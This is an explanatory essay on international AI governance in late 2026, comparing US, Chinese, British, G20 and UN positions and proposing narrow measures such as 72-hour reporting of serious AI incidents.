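On 19 November 2026, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any form of "globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which used White House press pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The difference matters a little because "globalist" directly rules out an international commission, while "robust" could leave room for a weak one. Neither version amounts to consent to inspections or binding limits.

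At home, the US government was relying on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors might learn much of what a commission would want to know, but the companies' commitments to the US government give foreign inspectors no right to see the findings.

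At the Shenzhen talks, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). IANS reports that Xi also urged wider use of AI across the region's industries. China could support human control in principle and still refuse inspectors, and its position does not show whether it would accept a compute threshold or a tribunal.

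The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a G20 agreement in 2027, when the UK will chair the group. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would ask for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This warning is close to the premise of *A Narrow Path*, but the compact's three requests are much milder than a ban.

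The United States and China belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 meeting in Johannesburg and Argentina would not endorse the declaration, but most other members backed it. The UK could seek a declaration on AI in the same way, but it would not bind the United States.

The UN has an even wider membership. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* lists both among efforts that it calls mostly disjointed and reactive. The 2026 session on AI governance followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Safety was the top priority for most groups taking part, but governments' top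 priority was helping countries develop and use AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. A coalition that wanted many members would probably have to offer them computing power and training as well as setting limits.

Even non-binding promises can lose support when they become specific. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" on military AI in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that neither country joined a later declaration with more concrete principles, and that the declaration made some other governments uneasy too.

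GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* recommends starting with narrow, practical measures, as countries did with civil aviation and nuclear safety. For example, countries could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, and require that incidents be reported within about 72 hours. The commission could begin this work among willing countries. Members could require American and Chinese companies to report such incidents as a condition of selling AI services in their markets, which would give the commission some information about systems it could not stop.
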